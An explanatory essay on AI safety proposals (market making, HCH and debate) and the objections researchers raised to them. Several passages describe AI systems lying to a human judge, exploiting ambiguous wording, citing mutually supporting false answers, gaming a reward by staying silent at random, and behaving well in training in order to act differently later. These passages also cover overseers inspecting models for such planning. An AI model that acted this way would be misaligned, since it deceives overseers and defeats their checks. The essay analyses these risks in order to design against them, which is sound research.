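Hubinger's idea came from thinking about a market in which a trader can influence the event she is betting on. A "yes" share costs p dollars and pays $1 if the event happens, while a "no" share costs 1 − p and pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader has b dollars, too little to affect the price, and she can do something that changes the probability of the event to q.

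If q is higher than p, she should buy "yes" shares and then act. Her budget buys b/p shares, each worth q on average once she has acted. Subtracting what she paid, her expected profit is

b × (q/p − 1).

If q is lower than p, she should buy "no" shares. She gets b/(1 − p) of them, each worth 1 − q on average, and her expected profit is

b × ((1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1).

If the price is 50 cents and her budget is $1, she earns 60 cents from an action that raises the probability to 0.8 and 80 cents from one that lowers it to 0.1, so she would choose the second. She earns more the further the probability moves in either direction, and nothing if it doesn't change.

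Adv's reward is a simpler version of this profit, and the two can rank arguments differently. At a price of 70 cents, the trader would earn about 43 cents per dollar by raising the probability to 1, and about 67 cents by lowering it to 0.5, because "no" shares cost only 30 cents. Adv would get a larger reward for raising it, because that moves the probability by 0.3 rather than 0.2. This affects the order of the arguments but shouldn't affect where they stop, since both the trader and Adv run out of profitable moves when nothing they can do would change the probability.

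Now suppose the event is that Hugh says yes, and the action is to give him an argument. The price is 70 cents, but someone knows an unanswerable argument that would lower the chance of a yes to 40%. She can buy "no" shares for 30 cents, make the argument, and hold shares worth 60 cents each. Other traders who suspect such an argument exists have a reason to sell before they hear it. So the price will stay at 70 cents only if traders expect no remaining argument to change Hugh's mind for good. This is why Hubinger treats a stable price as approximately Hugh's view after hearing every argument.

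Participants shouldn't earn anything for an argument that Hugh would later reject. If someone can rebut it and bring his estimate back to 70%, a good predictor will foresee the rebuttal and barely change its prediction. This requires enough rounds for the rebuttal to appear.

"Every argument" also includes only those that someone can find and has a reason to make. If preparing an argument costs a human trader 10 cents and her budget is $1, then at a price of 50 cents she won't bother with one that would move Hugh by less than five percentage points. Adv has no such costs, but it may miss two arguments that persuade Hugh only together, because the first would earn it nothing. It could avoid this by putting both in one message, if they fit.

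Some arguments that sway Hugh may be false. To discourage lying, Hubinger proposes attaching to each argument a frozen copy of Adv as it was when it wrote that argument. In later rounds, Adv can question the copy, look for contradictions and inspect its internal workings. Suppose one of Adv's lies moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.80. Adv would then earn a reward of 0.30 for exposing it, because the forecast would return to 0.50. Once M learns that such lies are always exposed, its forecast will stop moving in response to them. This safeguard works only for lies that Adv can detect.

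### Answers in words

A model that only answers yes or no is of limited use to a council that hasn't decided what its options are. Hubinger extends the scheme by having M give a probability to every text Hugh might write as his final answer. This suits language models, which already produce text by assigning probabilities to what comes next. M does well if it gave a high probability to what Hugh writes, and Adv does well if M's earlier probabilities poorly predict its later ones.

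M might initially assign a 60% chance to Hugh writing in favour of building the bridge and a 40% chance to his wanting to keep things as they are. An argument about the second ferry could then shift most of the probability to "Buy another ferry", an answer to which M had assigned very little probability. After training, developers can draw sample answers from M, and users get recommendations with reasons instead of just a number.

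Hubinger thinks this approach has an advantage over debate because Adv can raise any answer that Hugh might find convincing, whereas two debaters make the best case for just two answers. He otherwise expects the result to be very similar to that of debate.

### Katja Grace's liar

While working on market making, Hubinger discovered that it resembled an older idea from Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI. Her "How to buy a truth from a liar" suggests paying a dishonest informant whenever their information changes your mind. The buyer doesn't have to know in advance whether the informant is trustworthy.

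Christiano eventually decided that the proposal wouldn't work, because the informant could earn more by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Suppose thirty facts favour the bridge and twenty count against it, and each fact moves Hugh's estimate by one percentage point. If the informant gives him all fifty at once, his estimate moves from 50% to 60%, and the informant is paid for a ten-point change. If the informant gives them one at a time, alternating between facts for and against, Hugh still ends up at 60%, but his estimate moves fifty times, so the informant earns five times as much. Splitting the facts further may pay even more, because one report can contain details that point in opposite directions.

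The informant profits from making Hugh's estimate change direction, so there is much less to gain when all the facts point the same way. Moving Hugh from 50% to 80% in three steps of ten points earns the same total as one step of thirty, at least if the buyer pays by how far the estimate moves.

Hubinger's remedy is to make Adv myopic, so that it seeks only the current round's reward. A myopic Adv would present all thirty facts for the bridge in one round and all twenty against it in the next. If M simply reacted to the facts as Hugh does, Adv would still collect fifty points in total, but the run would take two rounds instead of fifty. That is enough for market making, where the rewards are only numbers in a training program and Hugh's time is scarce. It would help Grace's buyer less, because the buyer pays in money. A similar strategy, in which Adv reveals a long row of coin flips one at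 a time, also casts doubt on whether training would converge.

### Two designs from economics

Economists have worked on related problems with human participants. A self-resolving prediction market pays its traders without anyone checking the answer. *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) proposes one that uses play money and gives experts an incentive to explain their views. When trading ends, a random draw decides the payout. If the final price is 0.7 units, each share has a 70% chance of paying 1 unit.

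An expert who disagrees with the price does best to trade and then share the information behind the disagreement, because the price moves in the expert's favour if the information convinces the others. Traders in Hubinger's market have the same incentive. The shared information also explains the final price to readers.

Osipov and Osipov discuss a case with three possible outcomes, x, y and z, in which some experts know that y didn't happen and others know that z didn't. Each expert gives x a probability of one half, so their average is also one half, although together they know that x is certain. In the self-resolving market, traders who know neither fact might set the starting price of a share in x at one third. An expert who knows that y didn't happen buys at that price and announces that fact, and the price rises to one half. An expert who knows that z didn't happen then buys at one half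 and announces that too, and the price rises to 1. Both experts make a profit, and everyone learns that x happened.

The argument for this design depends on the strong assumptions that no expert can distort the final price by trading alone and that each behaves as if no more experts will join. Under those conditions, trading honestly and then sharing is an equilibrium. But the payout depends only on the final price, so nothing outside the market corrects a belief that all the traders share. If everyone expected a final price of 90 cents, whatever the truth, a trader who knew better would gain nothing unless she could persuade the others. Market HCH avoids this as long as Hugh sometimes answers a question, though his answer is only as good as his judgement. *Carroll Mechanisms* refers to a more recent paper that proposes what it describes as the first self-resolving market for unverifiable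 questions in which honest reporting is in each trader's interest.

*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) addresses a problem closer to enlightened judgement, which is how to find out what people would prefer after processing all the information available to them, when most people won't make the effort to do so. In one example, a company wants to know how much customers who haven't yet tried a new AI model will value it.

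Camara and colleagues add a bet to a standard method for finding out what people will pay. In that method, each person names the most they would pay for a product, the researcher draws a price at random, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than the amount they named. This gives people no reason to name a false amount, but also little reason to study the product. Camara and colleagues therefore first ask each person to predict the average amount that everyone will name, and pay generously for accurate predictions.

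The bet pays people for learning about others, but it also leads them to learn about themselves, because people share errors. Suppose a misleading advertisement has caused everyone to overvalue a product by about £20. The average will then be about £20 too high, however many people take part. Someone who studies the product and discovers the error also learns something about everybody else's answers, and can make a better prediction. People therefore have a reason to keep studying until their remaining errors are unrelated. If 1,000 people each make unrelated errors of around £20, the average is typically off by only about 63 pence.

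Camara and colleagues prove that with enough participants and large enough payments, this method can do as well as if everyone knew and truthfully reported what the product was worth to them, but only in favourable equilibria. In every equilibrium, the estimate is at least as good as one based on the participants' shared initial beliefs. They also prove that no method can guarantee even this much for some other quantities, such as the number of people who would buy at a given price. For collective decisions, they propose a similar design in which committee members bet on the margin of a vote before voting.

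The method estimates an average across a population, while market making aims at the view of one judge. The method also assumes that each person can learn their own value at some finite cost. A customer can do this by trying a product for a month, but Hugh may be unable to check a long technical argument however much he is paid. Market making trains a model to find the considerations for him, but it then has to deal with the model choosing them for their effect.

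### When the judge can rely on the predictor

In plain market making, Hugh works alone with the arguments he has read. If X stands for all the arguments that Adv could give him, the aim of training is

M(q) = H(q, X).

M forecasts Hugh's conclusions, but Hugh doesn't consult M, so M doesn't appear on the right-hand side and there is none of the recursion that defines HCH. All of Hugh's conclusions must rest on arguments short enough for him to read and simple enough for him to judge.

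Hubinger later changed the procedure so that Adv can put any question to M, including questions other than the one under discussion. Adv can then use M's answers as evidence. It might argue that the bridge is too expensive because M predicts that Hugh, after hearing every argument about the foundations, would put their cost at £22 million. If Hugh accepts this, he no longer has to work through the borehole readings himself. The aim of training becomes

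M(q) = H(q, X, M).

Now M has to be consistent with itself in the way HCH is. Its answer about the bridge must be what Hugh would say when he can rely on M's answer about the foundations, which must meet the same condition. Removing X from the equation gives the definition of HCH.

| Scheme | What M's answer to q should match | Who brings up smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| HCH | H(q, M) | Hugh |
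| Market HCH | Traders' forecast of H(q, M) | Hugh |
| Plain market making | H(q, X) | Adv, within its arguments |
| Market making with access to M | H(q, X, M) | Adv, by citing M's answers |

In HCH, Hugh trusts the answer about the foundations because a copy of himself worked it out, while in market making he trusts it because Adv would have earned a reward for showing that M was wrong. The market-making reason is strongest when the questions become simpler at each step and end in ones that he can check himself. For example, he could confirm the sum of a long list of numbers by checking one addition and relying on M for the totals of the two halves.

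The reason is weaker when the answers to questions depend on each other. The cost of the bridge depends on how much traffic it has to carry, and the traffic depends on the toll, which the council will set to cover the cost. M could output a cost and a traffic forecast that support each other but are both wrong, and Adv could cite each as evidence for the other. The equation for HCH can also have bad solutions of this sort, and Christiano said that someone would have to rule them out.

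## Debate and the answer that survives an opponent

Hugh has an easier task in debate than in market making. He only has to decide which of two AI systems argued better, rather than work out the right answer himself. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018), after coming across it while trying to understand amplification.

### The rules

Irving and colleagues call the two systems Alice and Bob. A debate goes as follows:

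1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each gives an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.

Debate is a zero-sum game, so one side can gain only what the other loses. One model can play both sides during training, so that neither side is strong enough to tell lies the other can't refute. After training, developers can skip the debate and just give users the answer.

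Suppose a hospital report lists a patient as allergic to penicillin. Hugh, who has no medical training, has to decide whether the patient's file supports this, but the file is too long for him to read. Alice answers yes, because the patient had a rash while taking penicillin. Bob answers no, because a nurse recorded the rash before the first tablet. Alice replies that the nurse was describing old eczema. Bob then shows Hugh the nurse's note, "new hives across the back", and wins because Alice has no reply.

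Hugh has read one line of the file. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of material that is too large for the judge to examine in full, but this works only if the debaters can't fake what they reveal. If Bob could invent the nurse's note, Hugh couldn't settle the matter.

### Why one line of argument can stand for all of them

The file also covers the patient's other medicines, a brother's allergies and an old skin test. Alice and Bob could have argued about any of these, and each statement would have had several possible replies. The possible statements and replies form a tree far too large to show anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it.

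A little game theory explains why one path might be enough. Let d be the debate so far, and let v(d) be Alice's chance of winning if both sides play as well as possible from there. When the debate is over, v(d) is the chance that Hugh picks Alice. Before that,

v(d) = the largest v(d + s) that Alice can reach, if it is Alice's turn

v(d) = the smallest v(d + s) that Bob can reach, if it is Bob's turn,

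where s is the next statement. In both cases, the value of the position equals its value after one particular reply, the best one available. So if both sides always make their best reply, the path they follow ends with the same value as the whole tree. If the skin test had been a stronger objection than the nurse's note, Bob would have used it. If the file had contained a better defence of Alice's answer, Alice would have used that.

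Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can see who won, and one game between two strong players is evidence about which opening move was better. A game between two beginners would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, Hugh learns little from a debate if neither system noticed the nurse's note, and he can't see from the transcript what they missed.

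UK AISI, the British institute behind the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, describes the single path as a replacement for a process in which debaters would produce every possible argument and counterargument, and judges would rule on every path. That process would take too much work to run, so debate is meant to give the same answers with a fraction of the work. It is a separate assumption that the full process would give true answers.

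Hugh also has to judge in an unusual way. If Alice drops the eczema argument and brings up the brother's allergies instead, Bob should win, because changing the subject counts as conceding the point. Bob should also win if he exposes one flaw, even if he never answers Alice's other points. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this unnatural, particularly when the unanswered point is the more moving one.

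It is harder to see how a single path through the arguments can settle a question that depends on weighing many things. They suggest that one side summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They don't know whether this works in general, though it works perfectly when the considerations simply add up.

### The case for debate

Hugh couldn't have found the nurse's note, and he may not know how hives relate to penicillin, but he can still see that penicillin didn't cause a rash recorded before the first tablet. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* thinks debate's main advantage over Hubinger's scheme is that the judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments.

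Each side also has a motive to look for the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Alice's story about eczema must agree with the nurse's notes, the prescription record and everything else in the file, while Bob needs to find only one place where it doesn't. They hope that, if the claim is true, both systems will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

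Nobody can define honesty well enough to score it, so if both systems were rewarded for being honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward. In a zero-sum game, they have nothing to gain by cooperating. Neither system has to lie, since both may defend the same answer. A system can also argue that the file doesn't settle the question, and its opponent then has to show that it does.

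In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the judge, Hugh, a further rule, which they developed at OpenAI in late 2019. He should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. He can then accept anything both sides agree on, and look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing two whole cases. The assumption may be false, but they argue that honesty is still the best strategy if an honest debater usually beats any dishonest one, whatever Hugh would do when faced with two liars. They hadn't worked out how the assumption would affect training.

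Which answer wins still depends on the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats the judge as part of the rules rather than as a player, and defines "debate error" as the gap between the outcome and the true answer. If Hugh, the judge, distrusted nurses, the best strategy for Alice, a debater, would be to attack the nurse, and optimal play could produce a large debate error.

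### Honest helpers and opponents

HCH also has a tree of questions, but Hugh and his copies (121 Hughs in the bridge example) work through all of it. In a debate over the same tree, Alice would recommend the bridge and state answers to the three questions one level down. Bob would dispute one of them, perhaps the lifetime cost. Alice would then state the three answers that the cost depends on, and so on until they were arguing about a borehole reading. Hugh would see 12 of the 120 lower answers and check one. He would trust the rest because Bob had a reason to dispute any false ones, rather than because copies of himself had produced them.

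Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a discussion of market making that this similarity might matter because any trust people have in HCH could carry over to debate. This would follow if a debater could always use the HCH tree that produced an answer as an argument for it, with the answers at each level serving as reasons for the one above. Alice could give HCH's answer and meet each challenge with the next level of the tree, until the dispute reached a question Hugh could answer alone. His verdict would match the answer in the tree, which came from a copy of him.

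Debaters don't have to use HCH's trees, however. A clever debater might support a claim with reasons that never lead to anything Hugh can check, for instance because they are circular. Demski thought such arguments would seem to break the link. In his 2020 essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he also objects to asking the judge to accept large claims simply because nobody has disputed them. He would prefer a judge who assesses each claim on its merits, but such a judge can't rely on the rest of the tree.

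Debate can also give a better answer than HCH. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on Demski's essay that HCH works only if Hugh can find a good way to split up the question himself. Debate needs only that the debaters can find one and that Hugh can check each step. A debater might think of asking when the rash began, even if no copy of Hugh would. In that case, people's trust in HCH would be no reason to believe debate's answer.

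Demski therefore looked for an argument for debate that doesn't mention HCH. He assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show the judge what is wrong with it. In his version, the judge rules after each statement. A debater gains 1 point for appearing to defeat the previous statement, and the one who made that statement loses 2. Suppose a beaten debater considers replying with a lie that the opponent will expose unless the debate ends first, which happens with probability p. The expected gain from lying is

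1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is negative when p is below one half, so it is better to concede. If being defeated cost only 1 point, the expected gain would be p, and lying would always pay.

After discussing this with Shah, Demski conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring system to a zero-sum one. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest from dishonest play under either system.

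### Two positions or all of them

Hubinger claims that market making should come closer than debate to what a person would conclude on full reflection, because it isn't limited to two answers. This difference can matter only for questions with more than two possible answers.

Allowing only two answers limits a debate less than it might seem, even on open questions. Irving and colleagues consider a person choosing where to go on holiday. If Alice proposes Alaska and the person would prefer Bali, Bob can propose Bali and win. Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best destination. If the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, a debate between two of them can therefore find the best of thousands. Bob can also use any argument against Alaska that a supporter of Hawaii would have made.

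This reasoning fails when the judge's comparisons don't form a ranking. Suppose Hugh would choose treatment A over B because it is gentler, B over C because it is cheaper, and C over A because it works faster. Whichever treatment Alice names, Bob can name one that Hugh would choose over it. If Hugh considered all three together, he might decide that gentleness matters most and settle on A. Hubinger's claim is plausible in cases like this, where hearing about a third option changes how a person compares the other two.

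However, Hugh can read only a limited number of arguments. The commenter on Hubinger's post argued that the predictor can at best forecast what Hugh would think after reading them without trusting their source. Those arguments may also be the most persuasive rather than the most relevant. A debate of the same length is supposed to reflect a much larger tree. Market making may therefore cover more positions than debate but fewer of the reasons behind each, unless Hugh can rely on the predictor's other answers.

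Hubinger later wrote that the market-making equilibrium was probably better because it wasn't limited to two sides, though he didn't hold this view strongly. He also thought either scheme could settle on a wrong answer if Hugh found some false argument more convincing than any true one, even after hearing every reply.

### Cross-examination

Debaters can exploit words with more than one meaning. Suppose the patient had hives before the first penicillin tablet, and eczema that flared up afterwards. Alice argues that the rash came after the penicillin and that such a rash is a sign of allergy. If Bob questions the timing, Alice can say that "the rash" meant the eczema. If Bob questions whether the rash is a sign of allergy, Alice can say she meant the hives. Neither meaning makes both parts of the argument true, but Alice can choose whichever one suits the current dispute.

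Barnes and colleagues ran into the problem of ambiguous language when people debated physics puzzles. In one puzzle, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air trapped inside it. A direct question can clear up one phrase, but a difficult argument may contain more ambiguous phrases than the judge has time to hear explained.

Their remedy is cross-examination, which is where Hubinger got the frozen copies of Adv in market making. Bob can ask a copy of Alice, saved just after she made the argument, which rash she meant. The copy doesn't know which part Bob plans to attack, so it can't pick whichever meaning avoids the attack. If it answers "the eczema", Bob attacks the link to allergy, and if it answers "the hives", he attacks the timing. Bob can repeat the question about ten times, and if the answers differ, he can show Hugh the contradiction. The questioning happens outside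 the main debate, so it uses Hugh's time only when someone quotes it.

People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues designed substitutes for copies to use in experiments with human debaters. In one, each debater has a partner who waits outside. If a debater seems to have changed the meaning of an earlier statement, the partner comes in, reads the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question. The other team then tries to tell the partner's answer from the debater's, and wins if it can. Barnes and colleagues hadn't yet tested this version.

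Cross-examination makes it harder for a debater to change its story, but if the debater tells the same false story every time, Bob still has to find the flaw and explain it to Hugh. Barnes and colleagues also thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method. Hubinger would also let debaters inspect the saved copies' internal workings, as in market making. Irving and colleagues considered similar access and expected it to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, but not necessarily to refute. Newer designs don't always include these protections. UK AISI notes that prover-estimator debate, a newer version of the game, doesn't penalise a debater for defining the same term in different ways.

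### Combining debate with amplification

Irving and colleagues suggested that small changes could make debate and amplification more alike. In amplification, developers could reward a model for asking smaller questions that expose inconsistencies in the answers, as a debater would, instead of training it to copy people's questions. In debate, they could train the debaters partly on statements written by people.

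Hubinger proposed a fuller hybrid in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*. The debate takes place between copies of Amp(M), which is a person answering with access to the model M. Amp(M) produces each argument, decides whether the debate should continue and finally judges which side was more helpful. M then learns from two signals, the result of the debate and the difference between its own output and Amp(M)'s. In simplified form, its loss is

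w × (distance between M's output and Amp(M)'s) − (1 − w) × (debate reward).

Hubinger also adds a penalty for signs of catastrophic behaviour. Apart from this penalty, training is pure imitation at w = 1, which leads towards HCH, and pure debate at w = 0. Developers could start with a mixture and raise w over time, so that debate helps M find arguments people wouldn't have thought of, while HCH remains the final target. The length of the debates has a similar effect, since stopping after the first argument leaves only imitation.

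One commenter doubted that the hybrid would keep the benefits of debate. The case for debate assumes players who do whatever helps them win, but in the hybrid the model advises a person who may not follow its advice. The commenter compared this to advising a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper, but otherwise follows the advice. To make the person play all three equally often, the adviser has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time. The best advice therefore differs from the best play, so a model trained to give winning advice might not learn to give honest arguments.

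Hubinger replied that he mainly wanted the process to end in amplification, so he wasn't very worried if the debate equilibrium changed along the way. He also expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly identical by the end of training, in which case the person would no longer distort the advice.

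## Whether each limit exists and training would reach it

The arguments for HCH, market making and debate all concern the answer that a process converges to. But a process may never converge, or it may have several limits and reach whichever is nearest its starting point. Even if there is a single good limit, a real training run may not reach it.

### When HCH has more than one solution

Suppose Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats whatever it answers. Then H(q, M) is simply M(q), and the equation that defines HCH becomes

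M(q) = M(q).

Every machine satisfies this equation. One that answers "build the bridge" does, and so does one that answers "Tuesday" to everything.

In a comment on Christiano's post about HCH, cousin_it described some stranger solutions. The machine might return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into writing the same text. Or its answers might express an irrational conviction that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Each Hugh would hear this from a copy he trusts and pass it on. Christiano replied that he wouldn't count on any method to find a good solution by itself.

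Building HCH up from one Hugh narrows the choice of fixed point. If he always passes questions on when he can and repeats the answer he gets, HCH-1 gives his unaided answer, and so does every greater depth. This picks out one fixed point, but its answers are no better than Hugh's own. If training started instead with a model whose answers Hugh already trusted, he would repeat those answers and training would never change them. Hubinger remarked that whatever selects the fixed point could have a lot of power over the final result.

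Even when HCH starts from one Hugh, it may not settle. Rohin Shah gave an example while discussing *AI safety via market making*:

1. Hugh receives the question "What is 100 + 100?" and asks a copy "What is 2 × 100?"
2. The copy asks another copy "What is 100 + 100?"
3. The third person has nobody left to ask and answers 150.

The other two accept this, so the final answer is 150. Nobody notices the loop, because a copy doesn't see what the people above him were asking. Shah argued that longer chains don't help if everyone keeps rephrasing the question the same way. A chain of 501 people still ends with someone who adds 100 and 100 and gets 150, while a chain with an even number of people ends with someone who has to work out 2 × 100. If he gets that right, the answer alternates between 150 and 200 as the chain grows, so it has no limit. The equation still has solutions, since any number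 works if the machine gives it for both questions.

### Questions that get smaller

These problems disappear if every question Hugh asks is smaller than the one he received, and every chain of questions ends in one he can answer alone. Researchers call this the DAG assumption, after "directed acyclic graph", a network of one-way links with no loops.

To see why it works, we can give each question a whole-number size, with size 0 for questions that Hugh answers without help. His answers to those don't depend on the machine. His answers to questions of size 1 depend only on the answers at size 0, so they are fixed too, and the same reasoning applies to every larger size. If Hugh is consistent, the equation has exactly one solution, and HCH-n reaches it for any question of size n. The solution may still be wrong. For example, if Hugh can't add, he will get the wrong total however well he divides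 up the list.

Hubinger used the same condition to argue that market making can find the sum of a long list. Suppose Hugh can add only two numbers at a time and listens to only two forms of argument. For a list with one number, Adv may give that number as the sum. For a longer list, Adv may cite M's totals for the two halves and add them. If M's forecast for a one-number list is wrong, Adv can earn a reward by showing Hugh the number. So if Adv can't move M's forecasts, they must be right for all one-number lists. They must then be right for two-number lists, since otherwise Adv could cite the correct totals for the halves, and the same reasoning extends to lists of any length.

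This argument applies to a market that has finished training. Shah worried about errors during training, because Hugh relies on M's totals without being able to check them. If Adv cites a wrong total from a half-trained M, Hugh gives his final answer as though the total were right, and M is then trained on that answer. Another commenter pointed out that longer calculations leave more room for such errors. If M is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, 100 of its answers will all be right only about 37% of the time. As a precaution, Hubinger suggested working through a share of the smaller questions during training instead of relying on M's answers to them.

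A more hopeful commenter expected correct answers to "creep up" from small questions to large ones. If Hugh understands how training works, he knows that a half-trained M is more reliable on simpler cases, so he should find arguments from simpler cases more convincing. The commenter admitted that this reasoning is much less natural when nobody can say which case is simpler.

That is often the situation outside mathematics. Hugh could break the loop between the bridge's traffic and its toll by asking for the traffic at a toll of £2, then at £3, since a copy can answer those questions without deciding what the toll should be. But he has to notice the loop first. Hubinger thought that Hugh could in theory avoid loops for any claim a computer could work out. Shah replied that Hugh wouldn't manage it in practice, and compared Hubinger's claim to saying that a person could in theory write down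 a reward that captures everything they want.

### Wrong answers that support each other

Market making can go wrong in the same way when Adv can cite M's other answers. In Shah's example, Adv argues that 8 − 5 = 2 because M says 2 + 5 = 8, and that 2 + 5 = 8 because M says 8 − 5 = 2. Both equations are wrong, but each follows from the other. Hugh would spot the error with such small numbers, so Shah asks readers to imagine equations too long for Hugh to work out, though he can still check that one is a rearrangement of the other.

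Shah thought this might not matter, because there are usually many ways to argue for the truth and M's errors were very unlikely to spoil all of them in the same direction. Adv could break the loop with any sound argument that Hugh found more convincing, such as counting up from five. Shah was unsure whether this would be enough, and both he and Hubinger wanted to see experiments.

Debate offers more protection because the judge sees a whole line of argument. If Alice supports a claim with a short circular argument, Bob can show where it returns to its starting point. He can't do this if the circle is longer than the debate. Shah hoped that such a debate would end in a draw rather than a win for Alice, or that Bob could win by saying early on that the debate was too short to settle the question.

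Another commenter proposed a stricter rule, in which debaters have to give up some of their score to pursue a disputed claim. By default, the judge doesn't trust a claim unless both sides accept it. Suppose a win is worth 10 points and each further step takes away 1. If Bob disputes a true claim that Alice made about the foundations, she can give up 3 points to follow it down to a borehole reading that Hugh can check, and she finishes with 7. If Bob makes a claim that he can support only with circular arguments, Alice states a different answer and loses no points. Bob can then either refuse to give up points, in which case Hugh doesn't trust his claim, or keep losing them without ever reaching anything that Hugh can check.

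The same rule handles arguments that branch forever without repeating. It doesn't help with a true answer whose only support is too long to follow to the end, because the judge has no more reason to accept that answer than one supported by a circular argument.

Other changes to the scoring can create new equilibria. In the game from *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a debater gains 1 point for defeating a statement and loses 2 for being defeated. Honesty is an equilibrium of this game but may not be the only one. Suppose every argument, true or false, has some reply that would fool Hugh at first. A debater who doesn't know whether her opponent is honest should then object only if her chance of success is more than twice her chance of being defeated in turn, so if she is pessimistic, she will resign at every opportunity.

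This is hard to distinguish from honest play, in which a debater who hears a good answer also concedes at once. Demski points out that early concessions would leave the models with little practice at exposing dishonest objections. He doesn't claim to know how to train models to reach the honest equilibrium.

### The coin-flip objection

Shah also doubted that market making would settle. Adv earns a reward only when M's forecast moves, so when M already gives the right answer and nothing can shift it, Adv would do better if it could make Hugh's final answer hard to predict.

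Shah first gave an example in which 100 numbers add up to about 1,000. Adv outputs the argument that two numbers picked at random were 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500. In fact, Adv picked two of the largest numbers. If this argument shifts Hugh's estimate even slightly, Adv has an incentive to make it. Hubinger answered that M would predict a rebuttal. Shah replied that this works only if Hugh has time to read all the necessary arguments, and gave another example of what happens if he doesn't.

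Someone flips N coins and asks how many landed heads. M and Adv can see all of them, but Hugh sees only the coins that Adv reveals, one in each round. At the end, he reports

known heads + (number of unknown coins ÷ 2).

This is a reasonable estimate if Adv picks the coins at random. When Adv reveals a head, the number of known heads rises by 1 and the estimate for the unknown coins falls by 0.5, so Hugh's answer rises by 0.5. When Adv reveals a tail, his answer falls by 0.5.

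M's forecast must move too, because M can't predict which coins Adv will choose. Suppose there are 100 coins, 60 of them heads, and only ten rounds. M predicts that Hugh will see six heads, so it forecasts that he will say 6 + 45 = 51, even though it can identify 60 as the true answer. If the first coin is a head, the forecast rises to about 51.4, and if it is a tail, the forecast falls to about 50.5. With a very large number of coins, about half of them heads, each coin shown moves M's forecast by almost 0.5. Adv therefore receives a reward in every round.

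If there were enough rounds to reveal every coin, M could forecast 60 from the start, and Adv would get no reward. But Adv could then reveal nothing in some randomly chosen rounds. M could no longer predict which coins Hugh would see, so its forecast would move again and Adv would get a reward. Shah suspected that any stable outcome would require such random choices, and that M would therefore give the right answer only some of the time.

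Hugh could avoid the problem by judging the evidence differently. Shah accepted this for the coins but thought it unreasonable to assume that Hugh would find a suitable method for every question.

### What a myopic adversary may consider

Hubinger replied that Hugh doesn't need to see every coin if he can rely on M's predictions as evidence. Shah agreed that this version could in principle solve any problem a computer can, provided its training succeeded.

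Hubinger also objected that an Adv that stays silent to keep M uncertain isn't myopic. Shah, who used "myopic" in a different sense, thought it was, because random silence earns Adv a higher expected reward at each individual step, even ignoring later steps.

Hubinger wants Adv to take M as given and choose the argument that moves M's forecast most, without considering how M came to expect that kind of argument. Adv would then be like a football player who takes a penalty by looking only at which way today's goalkeeper is leaning and shooting the other way. Another player might mix left and right because goalkeepers study his past kicks and would learn to expect a favourite side. Hubinger compared his approach to causal decision theory, on which a choice should depend only on what it would bring about. This matters to him because he thinks a model that takes such indirect effects into account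 could still be deceptive, even if it seeks only its immediate reward.

When Shah asked how developers would train a model like that, Hubinger suggested starting with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards each step separately. This wouldn't discourage myopia, but it wouldn't guarantee it. So *AI safety via market making* adds an overseer, a person who inspects the internal workings of both models with M's help. If the overseer finds signs of planning over several steps, training penalises the model.

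Hubinger thinks this check would be easier for market making than for debate. A debater has to plan ahead within a debate, so an overseer would have to establish that its plans stop when the debate ends. If its plans extend further, the debater might behave well during training so that it can act differently once people use it. In market making, neither model needs to plan ahead, so any planning is a warning sign. M needs checking too, because a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. Hubinger said it was still "pretty unknown" whether this approach would work.

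Shah thought the scheme would fail in training. He guessed that M wouldn't end up reporting the true number of heads even with unlimited data, capacity and exploration. Adv optimises only for its immediate reward, but its arguments change the situation it faces in the next round, so the set-up is neither a standard learning problem for one model nor a proper game between two.

Hubinger's definition removes Adv's incentive to stay silent at random, but it doesn't seem to give Adv an incentive to do anything else. If M always reports 60, Adv gets no reward whatever it does, so nothing stops it from drifting into occasional silence. Hugh's final answers would then start to vary, M would learn to forecast the new answers, and Adv could earn rewards again. Shah's worry therefore seems to apply even to an adversary that is myopic in Hubinger's sense.

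He was more confident about the other two schemes. He thought one could prove that debate reaches its equilibrium when a model trains against itself, because debate is a zero-sum game. That equilibrium depends on the judge, so the answer debate settles on may not be true. He also expected one could prove that amplification by imitation would find the right number of heads, because no step in counting coins depends on its own answer. If Hugh splits the coins in half each time, seven levels of copies are enough for 100 coins.

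### When to stop

Anyone training a market-making model must decide how long Adv argues. M can learn different things depending on whether Adv stops after a set number of rounds or when M's forecast settles.

With a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict what Hugh will think after the last round. For a simple question, this may be the same as his settled view. A commenter noted that on a hard question his opinion might be almost random, depending on his background and the arguments he had heard so far. This would do less harm if he stayed close to 50% until he had good reason to move, but most people find that difficult.

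The commenter gave the example of an educated person in 1690 who is asked whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about this for centuries without settling it. They still don't fully understand whether it is rational to vote, or what stops harmful ideas from spreading where speech is free. If M had to predict what the person from 1690 would eventually conclude, no training run could last long enough to supply the answer.

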